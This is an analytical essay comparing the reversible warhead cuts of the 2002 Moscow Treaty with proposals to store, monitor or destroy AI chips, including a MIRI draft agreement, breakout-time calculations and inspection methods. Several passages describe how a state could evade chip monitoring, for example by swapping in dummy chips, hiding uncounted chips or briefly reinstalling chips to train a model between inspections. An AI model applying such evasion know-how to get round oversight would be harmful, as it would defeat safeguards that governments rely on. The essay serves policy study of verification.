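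The largest group of warheads in the planned force was the up to 1,152 on Trident missiles. If a fault disabled all of them, the United States would need about that many spares. In late 2009 it had roughly 2,600 undeployed strategic warheads, more than twice as many. Spares of one design cannot always replace warheads of another, so a cautious planner would want more than 1,152. Even so, technical failure alone does not easily explain a reserve of 2,600.

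The other reason was political change. Powell wrote that the United States could not forecast which nation, combination of nations or non-state group might threaten it. The Defense Department gave the example of a new hostile coalition whose members had weapons of mass destruction.

The leaked review described a nuclear conflict with Russia as "plausible" but "not expected". But a passage marked secret said that the United States might need to revise its force levels if relations with Russia worsened significantly. Moscow therefore had some reason to think that the reserve was partly aimed at Russia.

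Paine thought this contradicted Powell's testimony to the senators that Bush would feel safe with 1,700-2,200 warheads even if Russia stayed at 6,000. Paine argued that in that case the United States did not need a large responsive force. He quoted Rumsfeld as saying that if another country tried to "sprint toward parity or superiority", the United States would respond with reserve warheads and uploading. Paine also doubted that any president could resist the political pressure to respond if Russia got far ahead.

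Paine was right that the two statements are inconsistent. The administration could consistently have said that 2,200 warheads were enough in 2002 but might not be enough later, which is roughly what Rumsfeld's answer implies. But in that case American security did depend on what Russia did, and this weakens the case for a treaty without verification.

### The rules against a build-up

The administration acknowledged in its analysis that the treaty did not prevent a build-up before the last day of 2012. Until then, according to a passage that Paine quotes, each party was "free to maintain whatever level of strategic nuclear warheads it deems appropriate".

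Paine added that a country could technically comply by announcing, just before the deadline, that enough of its force had gone into overhaul. He did not expect either government to do this, but he thought the treaty's lack of any safeguard against it set a terrible precedent.

START did little to restrain a build-up, since the US Navy could have added 1,152 warheads to its working submarines without changing the American START total. A build-up that lasted beyond the deadline would have broken the Moscow Treaty, unless the country had first withdrawn on three months' notice or waited for the treaty to expire.

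The treaty's supporters relied on good relations between the United States and Russia rather than on the treaty's rules. In the 2003 floor debate, Lugar told the Senate that "we will do this on our own schedules", according to the Congressional Record. Former Senator Sam Nunn called it a "good-faith treaty". Testimony from 2002 published by NTI supported that view. It described the treaty's substance as "admittedly sparse" and placed more value on the presidents' joint statement and the new relationship between the countries. That relationship restrained both countries while it lasted, but it could deteriorate just when either side might want its warheads back.

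The United States and Russia had also made a wider commitment to irreversible cuts. At the 2000 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty's members agreed on a list of practical steps towards disarmament. One step was to apply the principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and to related arms control and reduction measures. The list does not specify what a country must destroy to satisfy the principle, and it is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation.

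The responsive force is hard to reconcile with the principle of irreversibility, since it was meant to make the reductions reversible. Paine told the senators that Rumsfeld had attacked the idea of irreversibility itself. Still, the United States broke no binding rule by keeping the warheads.

Some critics also argued that the treaty did not meet the legal obligation in Article VI of the NPT to negotiate in good faith on effective measures of nuclear disarmament. Paine told the committee that the Moscow Treaty was not an effective measure, and Goldblat wrote that it fell far short of what the NPT required. Powell replied that the treaty was a historic step towards disarmament and that Article VI set "no timelines or specific milestones". Powell's reply addressed the complaint that disarmament was too slow, but not the complaint that a country could undo the steps it had taken.

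### Stored warheads and theft

Critics in both countries also argued that terrorists might steal or buy warheads from storage, according to the Congressional Research Service. This objection applies more to Russia than to the United States. Lugar told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he was confident in American storage and appreciated the flexibility it allowed, but he worried about what would happen to the warheads Russia took from its dismantled missiles.

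Powell replied that both countries would store their warheads as securely as possible, and that the United States would help Russia pay for it. He added that the first step in destroying any warhead is to take it off its missile and secure it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought a duty to destroy warheads would have removed the danger quickly, since a warhead waiting for dismantlement also needs guards, and so does its plutonium afterwards. But destruction eventually ends the risk that someone will steal a complete weapon, while that risk remains for as long as warheads are kept in reserve.

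The treaty did nothing to make storage safer. The Senate partly made up for this by requiring an annual report on how the Nunn-Lugar programme could help Russia keep its weapons secure and accurately accounted for. But the programme's funding was unreliable. Lugar warned that if problems with yearly certification kept suspending the programme for six months at a time, dismantling the Russian weapons covered by the treaty could take 20 years instead of ten.

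The United States wanted flexibility, which made it harder to protect Russian warheads from theft. Paine argued that Russia would accept meaningful controls on its arsenal only if the United States did too. The United States could hardly insist that Russia destroy its surplus warheads if it kept its own, so it had to accept that Russia might have more of them to guard.

The treaty did not cover tactical weapons, which Biden described as "the most susceptible to theft". Mizin wrote that nobody in the West knew how many Russia had, and reported estimates from 3,000 to 22,000.

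### How much each country could reverse

The United States could have reversed most of its reductions in deployed warheads, but not all at the same speed. Russia was much less able to reverse its reductions, because it was losing the missiles as well.

| What left service | Could the United States restore it? | Could Russia restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve bomber weapons | Yes, in days or weeks | Probably, but the time is unknown |
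| Reserve missile warheads | Yes, in months on submarines and up to about three years on land | Only on missiles that it still had and that had room |
| Scrapped missiles and submarines | It kept most of them | Only by building new ones |
| Retired warheads | Yes, after a new decision and any necessary repairs | Unknown |
| Dismantled warheads | Not in large numbers, because it could make few pits | Yes, by manufacturing new ones |

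The critics' case against the United States was strongest in the treaty's first years, when the stockpile still had around 10,000 warheads and the missiles and bombers had plenty of room for them. It weakened as the Defense Department retired more of the stockpile. By late 2009 the United States could still have doubled its deployed force, but returning to the 2001 level would have required taking warheads back from the dismantlement queue. Russia could not count on the American reserve continuing to shrink, because Washington decided on each retirement alone.

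## Proposals to store, monitor or destroy AI chips

The Moscow Treaty let each government decide what to do with its surplus warheads. Anyone drafting an agreement to limit AI chips has to settle the same question for surplus chips, and researchers have proposed different answers. The most detailed proposal would let most chips keep running under inspection and switch off those that inspectors cannot monitor. A much simpler one would have each country destroy a fixed share of its chips.

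### Why an agreement would limit chips

AI chips do the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers use them for training, which creates a model by adjusting its internal values over a huge number of calculations, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Most chips that can do one can also do the other, so an inspector who sees a busy data centre does not know whether its owner is training a new model.

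Many people who want limits worry about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that it could cause human extinction. They would prefer to restrict AI models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Governments can, however, measure how much computation a training run uses, and large runs need many chips.

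The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. In 2025 a set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. Scher and colleagues calculated how long different numbers of H100s would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

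| H100-equivalents | Cost at the 2025 price | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31,000 | 32 years |
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 117 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Under 3 hours |

The calculation assumes that each chip uses a fast, low-precision number format and runs at half its top speed, which gives about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For 1,000 chips:

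10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days

A hobbyist with one chip therefore could not realistically exceed a limit at this level, but a large data centre could do so in an afternoon.

New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

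### Three things to do with a chip

An agreement could require countries to store their surplus chips, let them use the chips for permitted work, or make them destroy the chips.

| Option | What happens to the chips | What inspectors have to establish | Use that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage only | Owners switch them off and keep them in declared places | The chips are still there and are not running | None while the agreement lasts |
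| Monitored use | Owners run them for permitted work | What the chips are computing | Everything except prohibited work |
| Destruction | Owners destroy them under supervision | The chips were real and no longer work | None, permanently |

Inspectors have the hardest job under monitored use, because they have to distinguish permitted from prohibited computation without seeing the owner's commercial or military secrets. Stored chips are much easier to check because they should not be computing anything, but inspectors have to keep checking them for as long as the chips exist. Once inspectors have watched a chip's destruction, they never have to check it again.

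None of the options deals with chips that a country has failed to declare.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a complete draft agreement of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, while a Coalition Technical Body would organise the monitoring. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

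It would also ban research into more efficient training. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, developers could eventually train dangerous models on so few chips that tracking large data centres would no longer be enough.

Article V covers the chips themselves. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", defined as a group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building. An owner therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a large cluster among several rooms.

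Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into facilities declared to the Technical Body. It would also submit a register listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

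Owners could keep their chips. The largest data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the system, provided nobody combined them or moved them to avoid monitoring.

Under Article VII, inspectors would check continuously that the chips in declared facilities were doing only permitted work, such as running existing models. If the Technical Body decided it could not verify this at a facility, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. This switch-off requirement is the closest the draft comes to a storage-only rule.

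Article V would also count chips declared surplus or broken as working chips until their certified destruction, which the Technical Body would coordinate. The draft does not require countries to destroy surplus chips, but it gives them no other way to remove a chip from the total.

The 16-chip threshold is low enough that an unmonitored group would need two years to reach the prohibited level of training, but high enough to affect very few individuals. However, Scher and colleagues think that groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. They expect authorities to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, and are unsure about those with 1,000.

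Under the proposed timetable, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would continue into the second year. This is hard to reconcile with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, so a country could miss the deadline without trying to hide anything.

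Smuggled chips are a larger gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large secret data centre if a government could gather them in one place, although a data centre that size would be hard to hide.

If one country suspected a secret site in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council's only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites and intelligence agencies, and a refusal would itself look suspicious.

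The draft also allows less intrusive monitoring of military and intelligence data centres. Governments would probably insist on this, even though these are where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

### Why the draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues concede that leaving AI chips in existence may make the breakout time too short. A country that decided to break the agreement would already have the chips it needed, and others might have little time to stop it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned both its existing chips and the factories and equipment that make them, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure.

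The estimate depends on closing the supply chain as well as removing the chips. A country that destroyed its chips but kept working factories could start replacing them at once. Its breakout time would then depend on its yearly chip output and could be much shorter than a decade.

The breakout time with the chips still in place is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is deliberately cautious, and crossing it would not by itself produce a dangerous system. If a dangerous system took a thousand times as much, or 10²⁷ operations, a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish the training in about 117 days, and one with a million could finish in about 12. These figures exclude research and preparation, but they suggest that breakout would take months or a few years rather than a decade.

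Scher and colleagues still choose to keep the chips, mainly because people would otherwise lose existing AI models, which are very useful. Countries would also have a reason to join, since members could keep using chips that the agreement would deny to outsiders. They think governments can track chips and verify how owners use them, so they do not consider the longer breakout time "clearly worth the cost" of shutting off all AI chips.

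The draft includes other measures to make up for the shorter breakout time. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier for other countries to watch and, if necessary, disable. The Executive Council could cap annual chip production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips in preparation for leaving. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If a country tried to develop superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

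These rules would restrain a small country more than they would the United States or China. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to announce it a year in advance and surrender its chips. If that government were American or Chinese, a military strike against it could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is a hard problem and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

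The paper also mentions stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize the equipment if its owner withdrew. All three would lengthen the breakout time without destroying chips in advance, but a country would have to trust its rivals not to use these powers for other purposes.

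### Destroying a fraction of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler deal in a short social media post. The United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. He was answering the common objection that nobody could verify a deal to slow AI development. He argued that it is hard to check that a rival isn't using its chips to build more capable AI, but easy to check that it has destroyed them.

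Greenblatt thinks a comprehensive deal that worked well would be better, because it would let both countries keep using their chips for safety research or ordinary business. His proposal is for a situation in which they cannot agree on how to monitor such use, or do not trust the monitoring.

Each side would need a good idea of how many chips the other had. Greenblatt thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5 per cent, which he considered enough for a minimal version of the deal. He did not expect countries to start hiding chips until quite late, so ordinary business records should still exist.

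A reply to his post questioned this. Public estimates of chip production vary widely, and two estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50 per cent. Over the next few years, governments might not produce better estimates than independent researchers, and China might reasonably distrust records prepared by American companies and officials.

As with undeclared warheads, a small counting error matters more when the cut is deeper. The reply gave the example of a deal meant to destroy 90 per cent of a country's chips, when 5 per cent were never counted. The country would keep the 10 per cent it is allowed and the uncounted 5 per cent, leaving it with 15 per cent of its original stock, one and a half times the intended amount.

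That figure is slightly rounded, because the country would also destroy 90 per cent of the counted chips and not of the whole stock. With 100 chips, of which inspectors count 95, it would keep 9.5 declared chips and five hidden ones, or 14.5 in all. The same calculation for other cuts shows how quickly the problem grows:

| Share to be destroyed | Share meant to remain | Share that remains if 5% went uncounted | Excess over the intended amount |
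|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 75% | 25% | 28.75% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

The hidden chips hardly matter after a 50 per cent cut, but after a 99 per cent cut they are most of what the country has left. Greenblatt's margin of 5 per cent is therefore good enough for a moderate cut but not for one meant to leave either side with almost nothing.

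The deal would also have to measure computing capacity instead of the number of chips. Otherwise a country could meet its quota by destroying its oldest chips and keeping its most powerful ones. Any reduction would not last long if factories kept producing replacements, so the two countries would need to limit production as well.

### Plan A and "Cull the GPUs"

Greenblatt referred readers to a post by Daniel Kokotajlo called "Cull the GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI. In its largest recent work, the group recommends that countries keep their chips and monitor how the chips are used.

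The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which developers then build in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and that it deliberately assumes governments will follow the group's advice.

He and his colleagues list loss of control over AI first among their reasons for wanting the delay, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues worry about many of the same dangers but put more emphasis on extinction.

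In the scenario, each country regulates its own AI companies and lets the others verify what they do. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two governments tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers and send auditors and inspectors to make sure they comply. The governments trace existing chips through customer records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips.

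Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the plan, give a similar figure of about 99 per cent for the share of relevant computing capacity in large data centres that governments could declare. They report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1-1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent would still amount to 150,000. The plan's supporters answer that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects, which would have far more computing capacity and would continue to develop AI under supervision.

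That answer would not work for the MIRI draft, which would stop the open projects from advancing. A secret project would then need only enough chips to train a dangerous model, however many chips the rest of the world had. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. The same 150,000 missing chips would therefore be a more serious problem for an agreement that halts AI development than for one that slows it.

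Some readers of the scenario have asked why governments capable of such a deal would not also destroy many of their chips. If the deal collapsed with those chips intact, the race could restart at full speed. Destroying them would slow the restart, but it would also leave less computing capacity for the open projects that are supposed to stay ahead of any secret one.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that verification would remove the need for trust. Each country would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to believe that its rival was not using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist, and that some core work on inspections and large-scale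 monitoring has not started or is not on track.

Other researchers are more hopeful about the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example by building and installing special-purpose verification hardware. This is consistent with Friedman's account of how little governments have done so far, and it suggests that a country wanting an agreement tomorrow would have fewer options than one that had spent several years preparing.

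### How inspectors could check stored chips

Inspectors could start checking the location of chips with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to ensure that none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of that work adds that they could examine chips for tampering. For a store of chips that are switched off, these methods could fit together as follows:

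1. The owner submits a register with the type, serial number and location of every chip.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare them with the register.
3. They test a random sample to make sure that the chips are real and working.
4. They put seals on the racks or containers and cameras at the exits.
5. They install meters on the electricity supply.
6. They return without much warning to repeat the count and check the seals.

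The random test guards against a country that replaces some of its chips with dummies. Suppose a store should contain 10,000 chips, but the country has replaced 100 of them. If inspectors test 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. The missing chips would need 117 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors who repeated the test every three months would probably discover the swap before the run finished.

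Electricity meters would reveal whether an owner was using the chips inside the store. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would use 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A store with only lights and cameras should use a tiny fraction of that. Even 16 running chips would add about 11 kilowatts, which should be noticeable if nothing else in the building uses much power. Meters would not detect the removal of chips, so the store also needs seals and repeated counts.

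The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses such methods on a large scale. According to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

Remote checks are less dependable for now. Several servers could roughly locate a chip by exchanging signals with it, since the delay depends partly on distance. But MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake the location. Scher and colleagues think developing secure on-chip controls could take another two to five years. Owners would then need to replace their chips or retrofit them, and retrofitting might take one to two years.

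Monitored use requires all of these checks and several more. Operators would have to keep a record of what their chips computed, and inspectors could rerun some of the work on equipment that both sides trusted. Inspectors could also look for the patterns of power use and network traffic typical of large training runs. Another method is to allow only slow connections between chips. Training usually needs much faster connections than inference does, so the owner could still run existing models but would struggle to train large new ones.

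These methods become less reliable if developers learn to train across many distant clusters or to disguise what they are doing. Requiring chips to be switched off avoids this problem, because any computation is then a violation.

### How inspectors could check destruction

The MIRI draft outlines a procedure for destroying chips but leaves the technical details to an annex that does not yet exist. A country could destroy chips only with inspectors present and by a method approved by the Technical Body, which would receive a destruction certificate. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling the parts without permission.

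Before a chip is shredded, inspectors would want to match it to the register and test it. Otherwise, a country could present broken chips or convincing copies and keep the real ones. The draft counts broken chips as working until their destruction is certified. This rule would remove part of the incentive to cheat in this way, because a country would have to account for every registered chip. Governments might also buy broken chips cheaply from their owners so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

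Greenblatt is right that checking destruction is easier than checking use. Inspectors need no access to an owner's software or data, and they don't have to monitor a chip once it is destroyed. But inspectors who count the destroyed chips still don't know how many the country has left. To find that out, they need the same supply records, searches and intelligence as under any other agreement.

### Whether anyone proposes storage alone

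None of these proposals relies on storage alone. The MIRI draft includes "storage and compensation programmes", but these would pay owners to bring chips into monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running permitted work. *Plan A* also relies on monitored use, while Greenblatt's proposal relies on destruction.

A storage-only regime is therefore an extreme case. The MIRI draft would become one if the Technical Body decided it could not verify permitted use at any facility and ordered owners to switch everything off. This might happen at the start of an agreement. Scher and colleagues write that, until remote monitoring is secure, chips will probably need continuous on-site inspection or have to stay off. If there were too few trained inspectors, countries might temporarily store many of their chips.

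Storing chips permanently would be unattractive because owners would lose the use of them, as they would under destruction, while other countries would still face the short breakout time that worries Scher and colleagues. The main advantages of storage are that inspections could begin quickly and governments could later reverse their decision.

By early October 2026, no government had publicly adopted a plan to store, monitor or destroy AI chips under an international agreement. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their draft agreement did not exist, and suggested that the United States and China begin by making joint declarations and exchanging information. American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but they do not limit how many the United States may have.

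Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition asking for the government to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate any slowdown with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had broadly endorsed it. He had also come to think that *Plan A* should have included more domestic regulation before the deal with China, because a country with such rules at home would find it easier to negotiate them abroad.

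## How stored chips compare with stored warheads

An agreement that only required AI chips to be stored would be the closest AI counterpart to the Moscow Treaty, although no current proposal relies on storage alone. Governments would agree on how many chips could stay in use, and owners would switch off the rest and keep them. Critics of the treaty argued that its cuts were reversible because the United States kept the removed warheads usable, kept the missiles to carry them, could put them back faster than Russia could respond, and was free to do so. Under a storage-only chip agreement, critics could make much the same argument about any country with a large stock of chips.

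### The four claims applied to chips

Stored chips probably keep better than stored warheads. The tritium in a warhead decays and has to be replaced from time to time, while nothing in a chip decays that way. Power supplies and cooling pumps may fail after years in storage, but an owner can buy new ones.

Data centres correspond to the retained missiles. A chip is of little use for a large training run without electricity, cooling and fast connections to thousands of other chips. At about 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s need 70 megawatts before cooling, and few buildings have that much power. An owner who stores the chips but keeps the empty hall connected to the grid is in a similar position to the US Navy, which planned to keep its Trident submarines with about half their warhead spaces empty.

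A stored warhead fits only certain missiles, but stored chips can go into any data center hall with enough power and cooling, so an owner who loses one hall can use another. The owner may have filled the original hall with ordinary servers while the chips were in storage, and would have to remove those servers before reinstalling the chips.

A government can also make a data hall much less useful for AI training without demolishing it, by having the owner replace the fast network with slow cables. This would be like fitting a missile with a new front end that holds fewer warheads.

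How quickly the chips could return to use depends mostly on whether they stay in their racks or are stored elsewhere. An agreement that only required storage would have no rules on notice or inspection. A government could start reinstalling its chips at any time, and other countries would have to rely on their intelligence agencies to find out.

### How long 100,000 chips would take to return

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents in storage. If the chips ran 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, they would together perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2.8 hours. A run 500 times as large, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about 58 days.

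Before either run could start, the owner would have to get the chips working again. One comparison is the Colossus data centre in Tennessee, which is exactly this size. Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024 that Elon Musk's company xAI had opened it with 100,000 H100s. Musk wrote that the work took 122 days from start to finish. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and helped build the site, gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

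These are claims by two companies that both wanted to advertise the project. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* calls the 19-day figure "a little misleading" because it leaves out most of the project. The figure also doesn't show that all 100,000 chips were running on day 19. NVIDIA writes that systems of this size usually take many months or even years to build. The Colossus times are therefore close to the fastest anyone could expect, so they suit a cautious estimate of breakout time.

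The 19 days roughly match the case of a country that has put its chips in storage but kept a hall ready for them, and the 122 days match the case where it has the chips but no hall. For chips that stay in their racks, the table assumes a week to restart and test them, though a well-prepared owner might need only a day or two.

| Where the chips are | Return time | Breakout time, 10²⁴ operations | Breakout time, 10²⁶ operations | Breakout time, 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
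|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their racks, switched off | 7 days (assumed) | 7 days | 19 days | 65 days |
| In a separate store, with a hall ready | 19 days | 19 days | 31 days | 77 days |
| In a separate store, with no hall | 122 days | 122 days | 134 days | 180 days |

For a training run at the draft's limit, almost all of the breakout time is return time. For the largest run in the table, training takes longer than reinstallation if the country has kept its halls. A run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations takes as long as a 19-day reinstallation, and a run of about 10²⁷ operations takes as long as a 122-day one.

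Return time matters more for a larger stock. One million H100-equivalents would finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in under six days, so nearly all of the delay would come from reinstalling them. That would probably take longer than reinstalling 100,000, though crews could work in several halls at once. Rules about where chips are stored would therefore slow the United States or China more than they would slow a country with a small stock.

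All these figures leave out research, failed attempts and the time needed to move the chips. They also depend on how much computation a dangerous system would require, which nobody knows. If it required 10²⁸ operations, 100,000 chips would need more than three years, so it would hardly matter whether they had been installed or in storage at the start.

### Whether other countries could respond in time

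Russia could not have kept up with an American build-up in 2002, because it was losing its old missiles and building few new ones. Two countries with similar stocks of stored chips would be more evenly matched. If one began to reinstall its chips, the other could do the same as soon as it noticed.

That assumes both countries had kept their halls. If only one had, it could start training 103 days before the other, even if both began work on the same day. The country without halls would have the same complaint as Russia in 2002, that the cuts were equal on paper but only its rival could reverse them quickly.

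Other countries could also take a while to notice that stored chips were back in use. The MIRI draft requires each country to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. A country with a hall ready could install 100,000 chips and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 77 days, 13 days before the next update. The draft has other safeguards against this, including continuous checks and 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. A storage regime that copied only the register could miss both the installation and the run.

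*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two AI powers, argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Between equally capable countries, this means that a short lead must not be decisive. It is unclear how short the lead must be. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-month lead had not decided the competition by 2025, but it might once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

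The timing of detection matters as well as the lead. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that if monitors discover a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". Chips left in their racks nearly create this problem, because once they are working, a run at the draft's limit takes less than three hours. If the chips are in a sealed store elsewhere and monitors detect a broken seal on the first day, other countries have about 19 days before even that run could begin.

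### Why a returned chip is not yet a weapon

A stored warhead is a weapon again as soon as crews put it back on a missile, whereas the owner of a stored chip must first use it to train a model or run an existing one. Other countries gain the extra days or months shown in the table if the owner has to train a new model, but no extra time if the owner already has a dangerous one.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Models have improved since, and some have military uses that fall well short of superintelligence. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and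 browser. A government with a copy of such a model would need only working chips to look for more flaws in a rival's systems. Stored chips therefore become a little more like stored warheads each time the saved models improve.

Storing chips has an advantage over limiting training. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they use more computation to answer a question, without any new training run. A limit on the number of working chips would also restrict this computation, which a rule that counts only training operations would not cover.

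### The model that stays behind

Under the Moscow Treaty, either country could have put extra warheads on its missiles in 2010 and removed them before the deadline. Once the warheads were back in storage, the other would have been no worse off than before.

Stored chips differ from stored warheads because a trained model is a file that remains after the chips go back into storage. A country could reinstall its chips, train a model and return every chip before the next inspection. The inspectors would find the right number of chips with the right serial numbers, but the country would have the model that the agreement was supposed to prevent it from training.

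Scher and colleagues' draft already has a version of this problem. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its limit and had published many of them for anyone to download. The draft would not stop people from using these models, but it would ban training them further with more than 10²³ operations, which 100,000 chips could complete in 17 minutes.

Storage would still limit how much a country could use a secretly trained model, since the model needs chips to run. With only its permitted chips, the country would have to run fewer copies or run them more slowly. But it could give the model to someone else, or keep it until the agreement ended.

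Occasional checks are much less useful for stored chips than for stored warheads. Counting warheads on the last day of 2012 would at least have shown how many each country could use that day. For chips, inspectors need to know what happened on every day between checks.

### New chips and better methods

Storage would achieve little if factories could replace the stored chips. Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents, puts 900,000 into storage and keeps 100,000 in use. If its factories add 300,000 a year, it will be back to a million in use after three years, with another 900,000 in storage.

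The Moscow Treaty did not limit production either, but this mattered less for the United States, which could make few new warheads anyway. Scher and colleagues allow for a production cap that would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. They suggest that governments unable to monitor the factories well enough could instead ban the production of new AI chips altogether.

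If chip production were unlimited, the stored chips would at least matter less over time. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically have a life of only a few years. This is partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so owners have reason to replace old ones that still function. An unused chip may remain in working order for much longer.

A production cap would stop countries from replacing their stored chips, but it would also keep those chips valuable, because there would be fewer new ones to make them obsolete. The MIRI draft's ban on designing more efficient chips would strengthen this effect. Tighter control of new chips would therefore extend the time during which a country could use its stored chips to break the agreement.

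Better training methods could make stored chips more dangerous with age. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling to a third each year, it would be 27 times lower after three years. A model that now takes 58 days to train on 100,000 chips would then take about two days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. Their draft bans most such research, but an agreement that covered only storage would not.

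### What idle chips could be doing instead

One objection to comparing chips with warheads is that surplus warheads have no civilian value except for their uranium, which governments can turn into fuel for power plants. Even old AI chips can still do useful work, and destroying them gives that up.

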